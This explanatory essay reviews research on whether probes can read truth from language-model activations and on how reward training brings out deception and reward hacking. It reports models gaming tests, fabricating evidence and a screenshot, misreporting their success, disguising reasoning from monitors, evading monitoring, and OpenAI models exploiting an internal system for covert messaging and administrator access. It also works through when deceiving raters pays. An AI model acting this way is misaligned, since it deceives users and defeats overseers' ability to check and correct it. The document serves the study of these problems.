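In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on LLaMA 30b. After training on other subjects, the probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements but only 37% to 41% of negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated statements to between 53% and 60%. CCS did no better, with 50% to 57% accuracy on simple sentences and their negations. In the model's last layer, its probes gave an average of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to those with one, so they had mostly learned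 to detect the word "not".

Later in 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported more encouraging results. They used probes to find directions in the activations that separated true statements from false ones across different topics and sentence structures. They could make a model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by changing its activations along these directions. This suggests that the model uses the information, at least for simple facts.

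Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, offer a partial explanation for the trouble with negation. They trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". By layer 4 the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind, but from layer 4 to layer 10 they got negated sentences almost exactly backwards. They were probably detecting whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the "not". Probes from the middle layers handled negation well. The difference between layers can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used late layers.

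Truth directions also worked less well for statements that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe trained on this task scored 0.82, while one trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57. Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also changed the truth direction, making it almost at right angles to the one without the question.

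Poulis and colleagues tested models with at most 9 billion parameters, so larger models may do better. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions emerge only in more capable models, but they doubted whether probes measure truth itself.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested Llama-3.3-70B on definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these generally worked well on the others, but such probes scored only about 0.55 when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, including the one where the model agreed with users, so the narrower probes' failures don't rule out a general truth direction.

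The dataset includes fiction, which makes it harder to say what this direction represents. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true, so a direction shared by statements about physics and about Tolkien's fiction may be closer to "correct according to the relevant texts" than to "true of the world". The former is more useful for predicting text.

Ying and colleagues also compared the model with its base version, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 in the base version and 0.62 in the assistant when tested on cases of agreeing with the user. Later training therefore seems to have separated representations that were closer together after text prediction alone.

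### What would count as a belief

A probe can extract accurate information from a model without revealing what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to forecasting share prices with help from an uncle who is always wrong. Reversing his advice gives good forecasts, but those forecasts aren't what he believes, and he doesn't use them when he buys shares.

They adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use it to do its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

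Probes provide good evidence that models contain information about whether simple factual statements are true, and Marks and Tegmark's interventions provide some evidence that models use it. The evidence for a general truth direction is weaker. When Ying and colleagues steered a model along their general direction, its answers got slightly worse, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them.

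Misrepresentation is harder to test because researchers usually score probes against the correct answers. If a probe classifies a false statement as true, the probe may be inaccurate, or the model may represent the statement as true. Researchers need independent evidence of what the model represents as true to distinguish these cases.

Some critics reject the idea of belief in these systems altogether. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model has no notion of truth because all it does is predict sequences of words. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that representing what is true could be a good way to predict those sequences. Their reply, like Steinhardt's argument about planning, shows only that the ability would be useful. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

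### Steinhardt's later work on reading models

Steinhardt later worked on a more tractable problem, finding out what a model has understood from the text in front of it. In 2024 he, Jiahai Feng and Stuart Russell introduced propositional probes, which translate a model's activations into simple statements. If a model reads that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, the probes identify the names and jobs, then use the activations to match each person to a job. The researchers trained the probes on simple templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

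They then tested cases where the model's answers contradicted the text because of malicious instructions in the prompt, a hidden trigger from training, or gender bias. The statements they extracted from the activations still matched the text. This is stronger evidence of a gap between a model's activations and its answers than the misleading-prompt test for CCS provides, though it covers only a limited set of names and properties.

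In December 2025 Steinhardt and colleagues at Transluce introduced Predictive Concept Decoders, which don't need a fixed list of properties. One network compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another uses only that list to answer questions about the model's behaviour. The system can detect jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and secret hints in a model's input. Because it learns by predicting what the model will do, researchers don't have to decide which statements are true or assume the model has a single truth direction.

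## How training for reward could bring out deception and reward hacking

### Training on human ratings

A model trained only to predict text has no supervisor to mislead. Developers usually add one afterwards through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to imitate their ratings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. Because the score covers a whole answer, training now optimizes the model's output over a full turn of conversation instead of a single token. Steinhardt thought a model could then use what it had learned from text about planning to earn better ratings.

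Ratings only approximate what developers want. Someone who checks an answer in a few minutes will miss some errors, and a model can score well by making the errors that raters miss. In his 2023 post, Steinhardt defined deception as misleading the supervisor instead of doing the task, "because doing so gets better (or equal) reward", a definition that doesn't require the model to intend anything.

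In one of Steinhardt's examples, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, often told people that a question had no single right answer when it clearly had one. Raters may prefer hedging to an answer that contradicts their beliefs. In another, ChatGPT said that tequila had a "relatively high sugar content", then denied having suggested that it contained sugar. Steinhardt suspected that raters scored such denials above plain admissions of error. He noted that human annotators might have written some of these responses as examples for the model to copy.

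### Why deception might become more common

Steinhardt expected developers to collect more ratings, from which a model could learn what raters tend to miss. He also expected conversations to get longer, so a model could infer a person's politics, background or fears and adapt to them instead of relying on whatever works on the average rater.

Future models would also be able to act outside the conversation. Suppose raters reward answers that agree with them and cite an outside source. If a rater is wrong about something, a model with internet access could create fake accounts on a question-and-answer site, post the rater's wrong answer there and cite it.

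Steinhardt's evidence that models adapt to individuals came from a 2022 study of sycophancy by Perez and colleagues. A sycophantic model repeats a user's apparent views, even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Models also gave less accurate answers to people who seemed less educated.

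These results only partly support Steinhardt's argument, because models trained purely on text prediction were sycophantic too. One explanation he suggested is that people online may mostly talk to others who agree with them, but he remained unsure because there is so much disagreement online.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at successive stages of training. Every base model (trained only to predict text) shifted its answers towards a claim in the prompt. Base models rarely dropped an answer they had already given when the user objected, but every version with further training did drop answers this way. Text prediction therefore seems to make models defer to claims, but not give in to objections. The further training included imitating example answers as well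 as learning from preferences, so giving in to objections may not come from reward.

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a widely used model. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, mentions the rollback.

### When deception pays

Inventing facts is risky for a model in training, because raters punish it when they notice. Steinhardt illustrated this with ratings from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer that nobody catches gets 6.5, and a deceptive answer that the rater catches gets 1. If deception succeeds with probability p, its average rating is

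6.5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 5.5p

This is higher than 6 only if p is above 5/5.5, or about 91%.

More generally, let h be the rating for honesty, d the rating for uncaught deception and c the rating for caught deception. Deception pays if

pd + (1 − p)c > h

Subtracting c from both sides gives p(d − c) > h − c. As long as d is greater than c, this means

p > (h − c)/(d − c)

Harsher penalties raise the threshold. With the other ratings unchanged, the threshold is 80% if caught deception gets 4, and 97% if it gets −10. But no penalty raises it to 100%, and at −10 deception increases the expected rating only if raters catch it less than 3% of the time. Mild deception requires much less skill, because flattery that a rater sees through might still get 5.5, which puts the threshold at 50%.

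Steinhardt therefore expected stark deception to appear quickly, with a model going from never trying it at a 90% success rate to always trying it at 92%. In practice he expected a smoother change, because people are easier to deceive on some questions than on others. Suppose a model's success rates on different questions are spread evenly from 10 points below its average to 10 points above. With an average of 80%, no question is above the threshold. With an average of 85%, about a fifth are, and at 90%, about 45% are.

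The calculation doesn't explain how a model would become so good at deception. Below the threshold, training discourages every attempt, so the model can't improve by practising. The skill would have to come from elsewhere, such as predicting text about what people know and believe.

### Optimization power

Steinhardt also worried about systems with high optimization power, meaning those that consider a large and diverse set of policies, or ways of acting, in pursuit of a goal. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, chooses moves for their long-term consequences but can only place stones on a board. A personal assistant that could browse the web, run code and carry out long-term plans would have far more optimization power.

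A system with more ways to reach a goal also has more ways to hack its reward. If an assistant's reward depended on its user's success and well-being, the assistant might gradually persuade her to lower her standards for success.

Steinhardt cited two 2022 studies as early evidence. Pan and colleagues found that reinforcement-learning systems hacked their rewards more when they were larger, trained for longer or had finer control over their actions. Gao and colleagues found that overfitting to a reward model increased smoothly with more training against it. Reward hacking that grows this way should be easier to forecast than the sudden deception in the threshold example.

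Steinhardt thought a text predictor could come to pursue the plans it represents even without reinforcement learning, because developers choose some training text by its outcome. For example, they have a model write several solutions to a problem, keep the ones that reach the correct answer and train the model to predict those. The model still predicts the next token, but planning towards the correct answer will help it predict that token.

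A prompt can also evoke a persona with goals. Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, insisted to one user that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone was malfunctioning, and accused the user of wasting its time.

Steinhardt put the chance of reward hacking from both deception and optimization above 50%, but he set no deadline or minimum severity, so even modest cases could count as support for his prediction.

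### An experiment with human evaluators

Steinhardt later co-authored *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which directly tested whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers tried one reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and another based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models.

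In the programming task, a model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program. The evaluators judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after RLHF, although the models were barely more accurate.

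| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. Their wrong programs became harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues tried to catch wrong programs with a probe on the model's activations. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the programs written after RLHF.

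In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to 482. By GPT-4o's assessment, more than 85% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded.

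When the researchers gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They attributed the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. However, when they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking did not return, which suggests that the missing text was not the only cause. They repeated only one of the three experiments, and without human evaluators.

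In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the missing text as realistic, because people short of time can't check a long document either. That is true of many raters, but a model that can't see the passage can gain little reward by trying to be right. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about RLHF when both models have the information they need.

The programming results are stronger. The code cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimizing for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people.

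### Cheating by frontier models

By 2026, reward hacking was common in tests of leading models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes many cases. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at one set of tasks. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

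METR also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested on the same software tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

The most serious case in Rogero's survey best matches Steinhardt's worry about optimization power. For more than two months, OpenAI models exploited an internal company system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator access. OpenAI discovered this in July 2026, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate. They then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

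The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

The 91% threshold assumes the model could have earned a 6 honestly. The threshold is lower for harder tasks, which may be why models made many of these attempts even though they were easy to catch. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds only 20% of the time and otherwise gets 1. The average honest rating is then 2, and the threshold falls to (2 − 1)/(6.5 − 1), or 18%. If the model can't do the task at all, cheating raises its expected rating whenever it has any chance of getting away with it. This fits Rogero's observation that some models reward hack on harder versions of tasks but not on the standard ones.

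Punishing cheating can also teach models to hide it. Rogero reports that when developers train a model against a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, the model can learn to disguise that reasoning and keep cheating.

There is some direct evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens the tendency. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested how OpenAI's o3 responded when its instructions conflicted with what the grader would reward. As training progressed, o3 increasingly chose the reward over its instructions.

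It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models. Another benchmark showed the same pattern except for Claude models, and a third showed the opposite. AISI found no clear trend and concluded that training methods matter as well as capability. These results don't support a simple link between scale and the rate of cheating, although Rogero finds that cheating methods have become more sophisticated.

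Models also mislead people in ordinary use. Transluce, Steinhardt's organization, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes a similar case from METR's records, in which an agent faked a screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that it had finished the task.

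### Deception, error or imitation

Some misleading statements may be better described as errors or imitation. For example, o3 told one user that it had spent a weekend reading something it had read in 36 seconds. The claim was unlikely to fool anyone or benefit the model. But a person could have said it truthfully, and o3 may have written what a person would write because it learned from human text.

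Reward is a more plausible explanation for other cases. Transluce found that o3 made up actions it claimed to have taken while working on a task. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* suggests that training may have rewarded the model for using tools successfully, and may sometimes have counted a fake use as a success.

Steinhardt's definition of deception doesn't require intent, but it does depend on why the behaviour arose. The claim about the weekend isn't deception in his sense if it fooled nobody or if reward played no part in it. A base model's deference to users isn't deception either, because a base model has no supervisor. But a confident mistake can count as deception if training rewarded it more than admitting ignorance. His forecast is therefore easier to fulfil, and its coming true wouldn't show that models scheme.

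Steinhardt reserved the term "starkly deceptive" for behaviour that can't plausibly be a mistake or general agreeableness. The term excludes false answers to questions that a model usually struggles with, so it would exclude many of the wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task. The fake screenshot is much harder to explain in either of those ways.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy, to distinguish lies from mistakes. Leading models often lied when pressured to, and larger models were more accurate but no more honest. This is good evidence of lying, but it doesn't show that the models lied because training had rewarded it.

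The best way to test that is to change the reward. Wen and colleagues did so by rewarding some models directly for correct answers. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled the evaluators far less often.
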